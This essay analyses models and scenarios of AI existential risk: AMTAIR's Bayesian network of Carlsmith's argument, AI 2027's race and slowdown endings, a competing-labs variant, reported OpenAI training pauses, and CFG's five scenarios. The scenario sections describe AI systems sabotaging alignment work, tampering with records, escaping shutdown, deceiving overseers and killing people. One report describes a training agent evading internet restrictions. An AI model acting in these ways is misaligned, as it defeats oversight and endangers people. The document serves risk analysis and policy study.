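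Cappelen and colleagues take the view furthest from Soares's. They compare their four survival stories, which include a ban on AI research, to layers of Swiss cheese. Any one layer is enough to save humanity, and the danger is that the holes in all four line up.

The framing affects when work on restraint is worthwhile. Suppose a campaign raises the chance of restraint by labs and governments from 20% to 40%, independently of whether technical alignment succeeds.

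| Chance that technical alignment succeeds | Gain in survival if either is enough | Gain in survival if both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 points | 4 points |
| 80% | 4 points | 16 points |

Someone pessimistic about alignment research should value the campaign highly if restraint can replace a technical solution, but much less if restraint only gives researchers more time to find one.

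Martin and colleagues also suggest a shorter version of Carlsmith's argument for people who think that long chains of premises leave out too many routes to disaster. It would combine the last three premises into a single probability of takeover given misaligned APS systems. An analyst would then have fewer places to overlook a route, but the model would no longer show separately how developers and governments respond to a failure.

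### Extracting a network from Carlsmith's text

Building models like these by hand is slow, so Meyer (2025) tried to have language models do most of the work. He describes his system, AMTAIR, in *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, a master's thesis in philosophy and economics. The thesis chapter *Context and Theoretical Foundations* estimates that each model took MTAIR between 200 and 400 hours of expert time. AMTAIR produces a Bayesian network.

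AMTAIR works in two stages. In the first, it prompts a language model such as GPT-4 or Claude to list the important variables in a text, their possible states and what causes what. The language model writes these as an indented outline, with each cause below its effect. A person can check the outline before any numbers are added.

In the second stage, the software uses the outline to generate a question for each probability the network needs. The language model takes the number from the text if the author gives one, and otherwise infers it, for example by converting "very likely" to about 85%. Ordinary software then assembles the network and draws an interactive diagram.

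For Carlsmith's report, the result has 23 nodes and 29 arrows, and it took more than 100 questions to fill in. One of the nodes is called Deployment_Decisions. Its states are "deploy" and "withhold", and its two parents are the strength of the incentives to build APS systems and whether the AI deceives people. The chapter *AMTAIR* gives its probability table:

| Incentives | Deception by the AI | Probability of "deploy" |
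|---|---|---|
| Strong | Yes | 90% |
| Strong | No | 75% |
| Weak | Yes | 60% |
| Weak | No | 30% |

The deployment node is a chance node, although its name suggests a decision. If incentives are strong with probability 0.8 and the AI is deceptive with probability 0.5, independently, the node's probability table gives a 75% chance of deployment. A single "deploy" state covers every developer in the world, so the node can't show one lab holding back while another goes ahead.

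The table makes some of Carlsmith's reasoning easier to examine. He argued in prose that commercial pressure and deceptive systems would lead developers to deploy, and the table shows how much difference each is meant to make, although the numbers aren't his. Meyer also gives the node an overall probability of 70% and attributes that figure to Carlsmith's model, but Carlsmith never gave a separate probability for deployment. Meyer suggests that "70% chance of deployment despite misalignment" would be a useful statement for policymakers.

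A list of premises in the thesis suggests what went wrong. It gives Carlsmith's credences for five of his six premises but replaces the one about incentives, which he put at 80%, with 70% for deployment despite misalignment. The product is about 4.5%, close enough to his 5% that the error is easy to miss. This version counts deployment twice, because Carlsmith's 65% for high-impact failures already includes it. A better language model would make fewer errors, but it still couldn't extract a number that Carlsmith's report doesn't contain.

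### Testing a policy on the network

Meyer describes policy analysis as surgery on the network, in which the analyst sets a variable and works out the consequences. To represent a complete ban on deployment, the analyst fixes Deployment_Decisions at "withhold" and removes the arrows leading to it from incentives and deception. With the probabilities used above, entering "withhold" as an observation instead would lower the chance of strong incentives from 80% to 56%. That would be wrong, because a ban doesn't make AI less profitable to build.

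The thesis's own example is a softer policy that requires developers to obtain a safety certificate before they deploy. Based on similar rules in other fields, Meyer assumes certification would be 80–90% effective. He lowers the probability of deploying a misaligned system from 0.7 to between 0.1 and 0.2, and reports that the risk of existential catastrophe falls from about 5% to about 1.2%.

Most of that result comes from the policy's assumed effectiveness. If risk is proportional to the chance of deployment, the new deployment figures give a risk between 0.7% and 1.4%, which can be calculated without a network. A network could contribute more by showing which systems the policy stops. Meyer's single figure for deploying a misaligned system doesn't appear in the node's table, whose four rows depend on incentives and deception. An analyst would therefore need to decide how certification changes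 each row.

Certification probably wouldn't change the rows equally, because a system that deceives its developers may also deceive the certifiers. Suppose certification prevents 90% of deployments of non-deceptive systems but only half of deployments of deceptive ones. The chance of deployment then falls from 75% to about 24%, and deception is present in 86% of the remaining deployments, up from 56%. If deceptive systems are the most dangerous, the risk falls by a smaller proportion than the chance of deployment.

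### How well the extraction works

Meyer's main validation exercise used a different text, a 2022 paper by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen on how near-term AI could contribute to existential risk. Johannes Meyer and Jelena Meyer, both experienced in formal logic and argument analysis, each turned the paper into a network by hand. The appendix *Bucknall Case Study* shows the structure they extracted. Their networks agreed almost perfectly on the main causes and effects, but some of their probabilities, such as the chance of nuclear conflict if AI compromises political decision-making, differed by as much as 30 percentage points. Each of them took four to six hours, while AMTAIR took under two minutes.

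This is evidence about how well two people agree, and it supports Meyer's decision to separate structure from probabilities, but it is much weaker evidence about how well AMTAIR agrees with people. Meyer reports that the software consistently found the main steps in Carlsmith's argument and that its probabilities fell within the range of human interpretations. He gives no accuracy score, though he suggests that 70–80% structural accuracy would be enough to make the system useful. In *Discussion*, he proposes adversarial tests, such as feeding the system contradictory or circular arguments, but reports no results from them.

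The published output also contains mistakes that checking the arithmetic would catch. For Carlsmith's argument, it gives a 20.8% chance of human disempowerment and a 95% chance that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Those multiply to about 20%, but the same output gives 5% for existential catastrophe. The 20.8% is the product of Carlsmith's probabilities for his first three premises, before he accounts for high-impact failures, and his figure for disempowerment is 5.4%. Even in a three-node test example about rain, a sprinkler and wet grass, the overall probabilities for the sprinkler and the grass are swapped.

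Meyer recommends human review for high-stakes uses and advises caution with politically contentious texts. The system can fail to extract reasoning that an author leaves implicit, and two runs on the same text can give different networks. He also acknowledges in *Conclusion* that standard Bayesian networks handle correlations poorly. One remedy he proposes is to add a node for a shared cause, such as the culture of AI research. A node for how cautious labs are, with arrows to both deployment and the response to failures, would give the correct 0.34 in the earlier example. But the language model would have to infer from the text that the author thinks both depend on caution, and authors often don't say so.

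Meyer leaves strategic interaction between actors, and changes over time, to future versions. The current network can represent a lab that deploys because incentives are strong, but not one that deploys this year because it expects a rival to deploy next year.

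## AI 2027: a race ending and a slowdown ending

A story can easily include the strategic interaction that Meyer's network leaves out. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells such a story, with two endings that depend on the result of one vote. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He and his co-author Eli Lifland were among the most pessimistic reviewers of Carlsmith's report.

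AI 2027 follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain, its Chinese rival DeepCent, and their governments. In October 2027, a committee decides whether OpenBrain should keep using an AI that may be plotting against it. In the race ending, the committee says yes, and almost everyone is dead by the end of 2030. In the slowdown ending, it says no, and a few humans keep control of AI.

### The evidence and the vote

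By September 2027, OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human. About 300,000 copies are running at 50 times human thinking speed, and the company makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. AI 2027 stipulates that Agent-4 is misaligned. Its training mostly rewarded success at hard tasks, and OpenBrain could check its honesty during training only in narrow areas. As a result, Agent-4 values research and influence, treats OpenBrain's rules as an annoyance, and plans to make its successor loyal to itself.

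OpenBrain's staff see only hints that Agent-4 is misaligned. When an older system adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment tasks, as if Agent-4 had been using part of its ability to sabotage that work. Probes of its internal activity detect a lot of thinking about deception and AI takeover, sometimes during unrelated work. The safety team has also built deliberately misaligned models and found that OpenBrain's methods couldn't reliably detect or remove scheming. But the probes give false alarms, and each of the other findings might have an innocent explanation.

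A whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. After a public outcry, the White House sets up an Oversight Committee that includes several government employees and OpenBrain's leaders. The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and DeepCent is only two months behind. A slowdown would give up the American lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. OpenBrain's chief executive proposes extra safety training and monitoring, which would let the company continue at almost full speed. The company leaders and defence officials making the decision would also lose much of their own power if research slowed.

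In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue using Agent-4. In the slowdown ending, it votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess, so the result depends on two members. AI 2027 attributes the second result to public pressure and the members' own fears, but the outcry and the warning signs come before the endings split, so they occur in both. No earlier event explains why two members vote differently, so AI 2027 sets the vote from outside the story, as a modeler sets a variable with the do-operator.

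### After the vote

When the committee votes to continue, OpenBrain makes some quick fixes that remove the warning signs but leave the misalignment. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. By November, DeepCent is three months behind. China's leader fears American power, and his safety experts have convinced him that misalignment is a real danger, so he offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause AI development. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why the US should stop when it is winning, and he rejects the offer. The committee gives Agent-5 more autonomy, partly because nothing bad has happened since the vote. AI 2027 describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which people had a plausible chance of keeping control.

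In 2028 Agent-5 persuades American commanders that China is building terrifying weapons, while the Chinese AI persuades Beijing of the same about the United States. Both governments let their AIs run a rapid build-up of robots and arms. A peace deal in 2029 replaces the two AIs with a single one, Consensus-1. The two misaligned AIs design it together to serve them, although it is supposed to serve both countries. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

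When the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain first locks the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use to coordinate. It also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which makes its alignment team five times as large. The researchers question isolated copies and catch them telling contradictory lies. OpenBrain's leadership then has enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down, and the company returns to systems that reason in readable English. The first of these, Safer-1, is also misaligned, but researchers can follow its thinking and learn what went wrong in training. Safer-1 speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. By January 2028 the team has an aligned successor, Safer-2.

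In the slowdown ending, the President uses the Defense Production Act, which gives the government emergency powers over industry, to close the AGI projects of five trailing American companies. OpenBrain buys most of their computing power, and its share of the world total rises from 20% to 50%. DeepCent still catches up by December. Diplomats discuss a mutual slowdown, but neither government trusts the other enough to agree to one. China's leaders suspect that their own AI is misaligned, but they choose an alignment method that won't slow them down, and it fails.

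The slowdown doesn't last. In February 2028 the President rejects a compromise with China in favour of a strategy called "We win, they lose". In April OpenBrain's AI reaches superintelligence, and some staff beg for more time to check whether it is aligned. OpenBrain continues because DeepCent is close behind. The vote to slow down has delayed superintelligence by about four months compared with the race ending, where it arrives in December 2027.

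The slowdown ending also has a treaty and a Consensus-1, but the American AI is aligned and tells the White House about the Chinese AI's secret offer to betray its makers. The committee allows a mostly fair presidential election. By 2030 the AIs have helped bring about a bloodless coup and elections in China, and countries are joining a world government under obvious American control. AI 2027 describes two plausible outcomes for the committee, which may eventually give up its power or seize more.

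### How the team wrote it

The authors wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, repeatedly asking what would happen next, and they scrapped the draft and started again many times. About 25 tabletop exercises (a kind of wargame) and comments from more than 100 people informed the work, according to its introduction. They weren't aiming for a particular ending, and this process produced the race ending. They added the slowdown ending afterwards because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point.

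*AI 2027* states that its goal is "predictive accuracy" and that neither ending is a recommendation. The team thinks the vote to slow down is better than the vote to race, but rejects many of the choices that follow the slowdown vote. The team's later work, *AI 2040*, recommends what Axios' *First look* (2026) describes as a verified slowdown agreed between the major powers.

*AI 2027* gives numerical forecasts for computing power, research speed and much else, but no probability for either vote or either ending. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, the host recalls that the team considered the race more likely, and Lifland doesn't dispute it. He says that both endings seemed plausible and that the authors would give different probabilities. One reason for including the slowdown was to avoid sounding more confident of disaster than they were. The similar length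 of the two endings is therefore not a sign that the authors thought the odds were close to even.

The drafting method also makes it hard to work out a probability from the story. If a story contains five independent choices and the author always picks an option with a 60% chance, the whole sequence has a probability of only about 8%, even though it is more likely than any other sequence. Lifland describes a related problem with surprises. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, the most likely forecast for any month is that it won't happen. Over the 30 months from mid-2025 to the end of 2027, though, the chance of at least one such event is about 60%. He thinks the team should probably have included more such events.

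Lifland says he and his coauthors tried to choose the most likely option for the big questions, such as whether AI is misaligned and how far the government gets involved. They knew many details were improbable. He recalls giving the specific goals of their misaligned AI a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

### Choices that don't branch

The vote is the only choice for which AI 2027 writes out two outcomes. Labs and governments make many other strategic choices in the story, and AI 2027 follows only one option for each, though it often mentions another.

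| Date in the story | What happens | Another option |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | China starts to nationalise its AI research | Leave the companies separate |
| January 2027 | OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 for its own research | Release it to the public |
| February 2027 | China steals Agent-2 | Steal Agent-1 earlier, or wait for a better model |
| February 2027 | The President adds security rules to OpenBrain's contract | Nationalise the company |
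| March 2027 | OpenBrain's AIs start to reason in a form people can't read | Keep their reasoning in English |
| August 2027 | American officials don't take up Chinese interest in an arms-control treaty | Negotiate |
| October 2027 | The White House creates the Oversight Committee | Replace OpenBrain's chief executive |

Some earlier choices, such as how well to secure Agent-2, may matter as much as the committee's vote. DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026, and the theft of Agent-2 helps it narrow the gap to two months, which becomes the main argument against slowing down. With better security in February, the committee might have been able to spend several months on safety without losing the lead. A government can't use the two endings to estimate the value of better security, because the theft succeeds in both.

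The move to unreadable reasoning in March is another example. AI 2027 says that if AIs were still thinking in mostly faithful English, misalignment would be much easier to notice and the story would be more optimistic. Much of OpenBrain's success in the slowdown ending comes from reversing the March decision. If OpenBrain had never made the switch, it might have had some of the same benefit without an emergency vote, although its research would have gone more slowly.

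The vote takes place only because OpenBrain notices the scheming. The authors think it "very plausible" that a real company would miss it, and they are unsure how much effort the leading lab would put into looking. If OpenBrain had looked less hard and missed the scheming, the safety team would not have written its memo and the committee would not have voted.

### What the two endings compare

The difference between the two endings cannot be attributed to slowing down alone, because AI 2027 uses a different rule for choosing events in each branch. The two stories are the same up to the vote. After that, the race ending follows the events that seemed most plausible. The slowdown ending follows the events that seemed most likely to lead from the same starting point to an outcome where humans stay in control. Lifland describes this second approach as conditioning on success.

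As an invented example, suppose that when Agent-4 is misaligned, things turn out well 5% of the time if the committee continues and 20% of the time if it slows down. A scenario that describes the most likely result of continuing and the most likely *successful* result of slowing down would have one disastrous ending and one good one. It would have the same two endings if slowing down worked 90% of the time. Readers can therefore learn from the endings how a slowdown could succeed, but not how likely it is to.

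Kokotajlo and colleagues write that the slowdown ending "makes optimistic technical alignment assumptions" and depends on luck and on virtuous people winning power struggles. OpenBrain has to find a working training method within about three months. Its later systems have to stay aligned as they become too advanced for people to check, and the committee has to leave the election mostly alone. The vote guarantees none of this, and a committee that voted the same way but failed to align Safer-2 could lose control just as it does in the race ending.

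Unlike the committee, the reader also knows that Agent-4 is misaligned. To decide well, the committee would have to consider four cases, because the AI could be aligned or misaligned under either vote. AI 2027 depicts only the two in which it is misaligned. It suggests in a footnote that most leading AI companies are aiming for one of the missing cases, in which a lab races ahead and things go well because its AI was never misaligned.

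The missing cases can change which vote is better. In the figures above, the risk of disaster with a misaligned Agent-4 is 95% if OpenBrain continues and 80% if it slows down. Suppose that with an aligned Agent-4 the risk is 10% if OpenBrain continues and 25% if it slows down, because DeepCent's misaligned AI might take the lead. Slowing down then reduces the overall risk only if Agent-4 is more than 50% likely to be misaligned. People who agree about what would happen in every case may therefore still disagree about the vote, only because they interpret the probes and the noise tests differently.

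### Critics and replies

In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published as his personal opinion, Max Harms argues that the race is the only realistic path in the story and that the slowdown contains "wildly optimistic miracles". He doubts that the American or Chinese leader would take misalignment as seriously as they do in that ending. He thinks people used to managing other people would conclude that the AI needed better oversight, when it needed a fundamentally different design. He also expects a country that rolled back its models to lose its lead. If both countries paused, he argues, opponents of the pause would take models elsewhere and start new projects, so only a global moratorium seems likely to work.

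The AI 2027 team accepts much of this criticism. Lifland agrees that the people in the slowdown ending get lucky and can't be confident that their AI is safe. The team spent some time trying to write a good ending that would still work if alignment took much longer than a few months, but couldn't make the geopolitics believable. One member described the abandoned version to a reader who had asked for an ending the team could recommend. In it, both countries' leading projects stop when they find serious misalignment, and their governments sign a treaty that limits computing power. Researchers then take anywhere from one to 20 years, or longer, to solve the problem. The team's failure to write this convincingly is some evidence that such a treaty would be hard to reach, but it also reflects a few forecasters' judgement of what sounds realistic, and political changes that surprised most experts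 would have sounded unrealistic beforehand too.

Harms also objects to details that the endings share. He points out that Agent-4 would have read *AI 2027* and would know that a committee might shut it down. He expects it to escape from its data centre in advance and set up devices that would activate if anyone turned it off. *AI 2027* considers escape in a footnote and judges it too risky for the AI because of the likelihood of discovery. The footnote also lists reasons this judgment could be wrong, including that races between companies might make the consequences of getting caught fairly mild. If Harms is right, a vote to slow down achieves less than it does in the story, because by October the committee no longer fully controls whether Agent-4 keeps running.

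Harms also objects to the assumption that a single company will lead. AI 2027 places OpenBrain's competitors three to nine months behind and predicts that the gaps will grow, because the company with the best AI does research fastest. Harms thinks that researchers changing jobs, published results and espionage will keep the leading companies close together. If several companies were at the front, one committee couldn't stop the most advanced work by voting.

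He has fewer complaints about the race ending. He expects more chaos, fiercer competition and slightly slower progress, and he doubts that a superintelligence would need biological weapons, but he agrees with the main course of events. He also asked Kokotajlo to compile statistics on how the tabletop exercises ended. A record of how often players chose to slow down, and what happened when they did, would come closer to a probability for each branch than anything in the story, though players in a game don't face the same pressures as real officials.

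Other readers worried about the effect of the format. One thought the two endings led people to pick a side, and that a third ending that differed in some other way would have encouraged them to think through events for themselves. Inference Magazine's *Review: AI 2027* recommends reading the work both as a forecast and as speculative fiction meant to persuade people of the authors' beliefs. Lifland says the team chose a story partly because stories reach a wide audience and make the subject feel more pressing. A vivid ending can seem more probable than it is, even when the authors sincerely aim for accuracy.

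### Several close competitors and an AI that resists

In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a variant by Steven Veld, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, which changes both features that Harms had questioned. OpenBrain now has two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, that are only a month behind, and Agent-4 prepares in case OpenBrain shuts it down. Veld keeps the original dates to avoid changing too much at once, but makes alignment slightly easier, the US government somewhat more competent, and AI persuasion more important.

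Competition makes all three companies less careful at first, because any company that slows down will lose to the others. They release powerful agents early. NeuroMorph's agent knowingly removes a safety check from a hospital's medication software, and four patients die. In response, NeuroMorph raises the share of its computing power used for safety from 4% to 9%.

Agent-4 handles much of OpenBrain's cybersecurity, so when Chinese hackers next try to steal the model, it lets them succeed and forms an alliance with DeepCent's AI. After the leak to the *New York Times*, the President orders Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, to test each other for misalignment. Agent-4 has tampered with its own records, so human experts find the results ambiguous. They still judge Agent-4 more likely than not to be misaligned, and the President has OpenBrain shut it down. By then a copy is running in China,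 and it spreads from there to commercial computers around the world. The story ends with a treaty that caps Agent-4's share of space resources at 25% and the Chinese AI's at 50%, and leaves the rest to people.

The government decides to shut down Agent-4 on evidence similar to what OpenBrain's committee had when it made the same decision in the slowdown ending. But the shutdown no longer removes the threat, because Agent-4 expected it and has already taken precautions. An analyst who models the shutdown as a decision node therefore needs an arrow from Agent-4's forecast of that decision to the precautions it takes beforehand.

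In the earlier example with two labs, a rival made withholding a system less attractive. Here, more surprisingly, the rivals also mean that the government loses less by shutting one down. Elara-3 looks more trustworthy than Agent-4 and is nearly as advanced, so the President can stop Agent-4, move most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris and continue the race. In the original story, stopping Agent-4 meant going back to a weaker system. It is hard to say how much of the better outcome comes from having this alternative, because Veld also made alignment easier and the government more capable.

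### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI, one of the companies OpenBrain could have been based on, paused some of its training twice in 2026. It explained the first pause that August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. The company wrote that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as they grow more capable, and that monitoring, alignment and security have to stay ahead of the risk. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for deployment while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while it ran smaller experiments to gather evidence about how the models behaved.

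According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, many other jobs stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment work.

The second pause came after an AI agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, as Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports. Later that month, OpenAI said that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, 2026).

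These decisions look different from the vote in *AI 2027*. OpenAI describes the August pause as its own decision, made without a joint company-government committee. It could stop some kinds of work while continuing others, then resume the paused work once it had better safeguards. The committee in *AI 2027* has to decide the future of one system that nearly all of OpenBrain's research depends on. A model with a single "pause" option would represent a two-week halt to one kind of training and the retirement of a company's best AI as the same choice.

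Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, didn't join its pause in August. Days earlier, Anthropic had argued that its own safeguards were strong enough to make a slowdown unnecessary, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI paused anyway, so a close competitor doesn't always prevent a company from stopping. But a pause gives up more progress when research is moving faster. At the pace of OpenBrain's research in September 2027, an 11-day halt would give up about a year and a half of ordinary algorithmic progress. Two short pauses in 2026 are therefore weak evidence of how likely a company would be to accept the much larger loss in the story.

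OpenAI also adopted a rule for future warnings. Its monitoring tools are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the run or evaluation, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In an influence diagram, this would be an arrow from the alert to the decision, with a fixed policy for responding. An inconclusive alert is enough to stop a run under this rule, whereas people at OpenBrain who want to continue can point out that the evidence against Agent-4 is inconclusive. The rule would be harder to keep if each pause stopped most of the company's research, and OpenBrain's probes gave enough false alarms that it might have had to stop often.

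## The Centre for Future Generations scenarios: five futures with ten endings

*AI 2027* has two endings, which depend on one vote. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) has ten, two for each of five scenarios that run from 2025 to around 2030. The four authors work at the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, and wrote the scenarios mainly for European Union policymakers. They did not assign probabilities to the endings.

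In the Plateau scenario, AI runs into technical limits. In Big AI, a few American companies dominate. In Diplomacy, governments cooperate after an AI system escapes its developer's control. In Arms Race, the US and China compete for military advantage. In Take-off, AI systems improve themselves until people can't follow what the systems are doing.

### From 25 parameters to five scenarios

According to its published method, the Centre for Future Generations team began with 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI policy, investment or research. It cut these to nine that seemed reasonably independent of one another and turned each into a yes-or-no question, giving 512 possible combinations of answers. Foresight researchers call this approach morphological analysis.

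Four of the nine questions are technical: whether AI agents can do economically useful work, whether they can speed up AI research at least threefold, whether safeguards prevent large-scale misuse, and whether anyone knows how to align systems too advanced for people to check. Two are about who is ahead and by how much. The other three depend largely on strategic choices: whether somebody releases a powerful open-weight model (one that anybody can download), whether the US and China both launch large national AI projects, and whether at least 20 countries or regions sign a binding agreement to restrict the most advanced models.

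The team then discarded combinations that it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, it ruled out a US–China race without automated AI research, because it didn't expect AI to become such a high security priority without that automation. This removes 128 of the 512 combinations and in effect assigns a probability of about zero to the two governments choosing to race under those conditions. The team also left out powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse, because it considered misuse more relevant to policy. It didn't think this combination was unlikely, so a future missing from the study isn't necessarily improbable.

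The remaining combinations fell into about ten groups, and the team wrote a year-by-year story for each. Twenty experts commented on the drafts. The team invited people from academia, civil society and government, but nobody with a direct industry affiliation. Some stories shared their early years and split at a particular event, so the study presents them as scenarios with two endings each.

Özcan and colleagues place the five scenarios on two axes: the speed of AI progress, which depends mainly on how far AI automates AI research, and the concentration of development, which ranges from many competing developers to a single dominant one. They accept that the axes are "not precisely defined" and that the positions are approximate. They developed the scenarios from the longer list of parameters and use the axes as a guide to the finished set.

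### Choices in the background

Company and government decisions partly determine how concentrated AI development becomes, but each scenario treats many of them as background assumptions. In Big AI, the US keeps control of the chip supply chain, and investor pressure and worries about liability lead companies to stop releasing their best models openly. In Take-off, the American and Chinese governments support their leading companies, which put off most alignment work because a rival might gain six months.

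The stories also include choices that don't lead to separate endings. In Arms Race, the leading American lab, a fictional company called FrontierAI, asks the government for an exclusive partnership, but the President brings in all three leading labs instead. This decision directly affects concentration, but the scenario doesn't follow what would have happened under an exclusive partnership.

Each ending therefore depends on its scenario's assumptions. Estimating how much safer Take-off would be if labs did their alignment work first would require a second version with the same technology but different lab priorities. Diplomacy is the closest scenario in the study, but it also has slightly slower growth in computing power and an accident that frightens the public, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the labs' priorities.

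### Arms Race in full

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, the online version of the study, lists four assumptions for Arms Race:

- The US and China both see advanced AI as decisive for national security.
- Attempts by one country to catch up provoke countermeasures by the other.
- Neither can verify what the other is training.
- Advanced chips depend on a few vulnerable suppliers, above all in Taiwan, and American export controls leave China short of them.

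In mid-2026 FrontierAI shows American officials a model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software, and the President starts a secret project with the leading labs. China discovers the project and combines its own AI companies into a state-backed consortium. In 2027 Chinese spies steal several of FrontierAI's models with an insider's help. China has caught up by June but falls behind again because it has weaker infrastructure and less practical know-how.

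By July 2028, projections suggest that the US could have superhuman AI before 2029. China's president fears this would give the US a military advantage that China could not overcome. He proposes that both countries pause military AI development, and links the offer to Chinese action in the Taiwan Strait. The US refuses because it could not reliably check that China was complying.

A month later, China's president either invades or blockades Taiwan. In the first ending, *Hot war*, Chinese troops land on the island. Both sides have largely automated their command systems, which order retaliation within seconds. Drone swarms sink aircraft carriers, and explosions destroy Taiwan's main chip factories. China strikes American data centres, and the US strikes Chinese ones. The story ends with the US warning that it will treat any further attack on its AI infrastructure as a nuclear first strike.

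In the second ending, *Multipolar world*, Chinese ships surround Taiwan. The US gives China 72 hours to withdraw, and China replies that it won't rule out nuclear action unless the US halts its secret AI work. The American President backs down. Both countries pause some military AI programmes, China lifts tariffs and guarantees mineral exports, and the US promises no new export restrictions on AI hardware. Outside auditors move into data centres and chip factories. The EU, which has helped organise the monitoring, argues that it needs its own advanced AI to do the job, and three wary blocs emerge.

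The two endings diverge at a decision by China's president, but the outcome also depends on how the US responds. If the US had a 50% chance of enforcing its ultimatum, and enforcing it meant war, a blockade would lead to war half the time. The scenario shows only a case in which the blockade leads to a truce. Neither ending shows China's president deciding to wait.

An earlier American choice may matter just as much. In *Multipolar world*, the US refuses China's offer of a mutual pause in July because nobody can verify it, then accepts a pause a month later, when there is still no way to verify it. Accepting the July offer might have avoided the crisis, but both endings come after the refusal.

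The team originally assumed that an AI arms race would lead to acute conflict, but added the standoff after feedback that governments might act with more restraint. The two endings reflect a difference of opinion among informed people, though readers can't tell how many held each view. The centre's background analysis cites a forecast of a 30% chance that China will invade Taiwan before 2035. That forecast covers many years and every way AI might develop, so it isn't the probability of *Hot war*, in which the invasion comes in August 2028 after an arms race and a rejected offer.

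### Choice and luck in the other four scenarios

| Scenario | What separates the endings | First ending | Second ending | Choice or luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | The result of FrontierAI's largest training run | *A bright winter*: the run disappoints, investment collapses, and modest AI tools spread widely | *Decentralised mayhem*: the run succeeds, a rival releases a similar model openly, and cyberattacks surge | Luck |
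| Big AI | The reach of an American order against open-weight models | *The agent economy*: the order restricts open releases, and Europe develops a competitive alternative | *Silicon blackmail*: the order also stops cloud providers abroad from hosting the training of open models, and Europe stays dependent | Mainly choice |
| Diplomacy | Whether alignment research succeeds | *Licensed utopia*: researchers learn to detect deception by AI, and a treaty licenses advanced systems | *Unstable pause*: alignment lags, and the US and China begin to loosen their agreement | Both |
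| Take-off | Whether the AIs were aligned | *The cognitive revolution*: AI brings abundance, and people stay safe but have less control | *Loss of control*: AIs seize power, and only 220 million people remain by 2196 | Luck by the time the endings separate |

In Plateau, nobody at FrontierAI can choose whether the training run works, but its success leads to mayhem only because of several later decisions. A rival, OmniAI, releases its own model with safeguards that outsiders soon break, and governments decline to restrict open models because public services now rely on them. A government has no influence over the training run, but it could use the story to find other places to intervene.

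Big AI has the clearest policy choice, but Europe also acts differently in its two endings. In *The agent economy*, the EU requires publicly funded models to be open, and a European company trains one that rivals most American systems. In *Silicon blackmail*, the European Commission steps up enforcement of its digital laws, and American companies begin to suspend their services. The American order therefore can't explain all of the difference between the outcomes.

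In the Diplomacy scenario, the breakthrough in detecting deception comes by luck, but governments can make it more likely. Before the endings diverge, the Commission pledges 35% of the computing power in its new AI centres to safety and security research. In the *Unstable pause* ending, a breakthrough becomes less likely because developers switch to systems whose reasoning people can't read, much as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*, and because the US and China hesitate to let outside scientists study their best models.

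The two Take-off endings differ in whether the AI systems are aligned, but nobody makes a different decision at the point where the endings separate. By 2030 the systems already run whole organisations, and their alignment depends on how developers trained them years earlier. In both endings, the decisions that might have changed this come in late 2027, when FrontierAI's executives dismiss some researchers' concerns about deception and the US government ignores a rival lab's request to slow down. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the AI is misaligned in both endings and only the vote changes.

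European officials, the study's main audience, don't control what separates the endings in any of the five scenarios. They can sometimes affect the odds, for example by funding alignment research, but each split would still be a chance node in a model of their decisions. In a model of the White House's decisions, the order against open-weight models would be a decision node.

### Should the scenarios have probabilities?

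The team considered giving the scenarios likelihoods but decided not to, because it wanted policymakers to think about each possible future and the decisions that could lead there instead of asking which was most probable. It did estimate how some features of each future would develop. For example, the computing power used for the largest training runs initially grows by a factor of 2.5 a year in Plateau and 3.5 a year in Take-off.

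The team still describes some likelihoods in words. The study's summary calls futures without major disruption unlikely, and the title of the press release, *Business as usual AI future is impossible, warns new scenario analysis*, goes further. A later report from the Centre for Future Generations, *The geopolitics of AGI*, says that AGI "could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier". One official might read "plausibly" as 10% and another as 60%.

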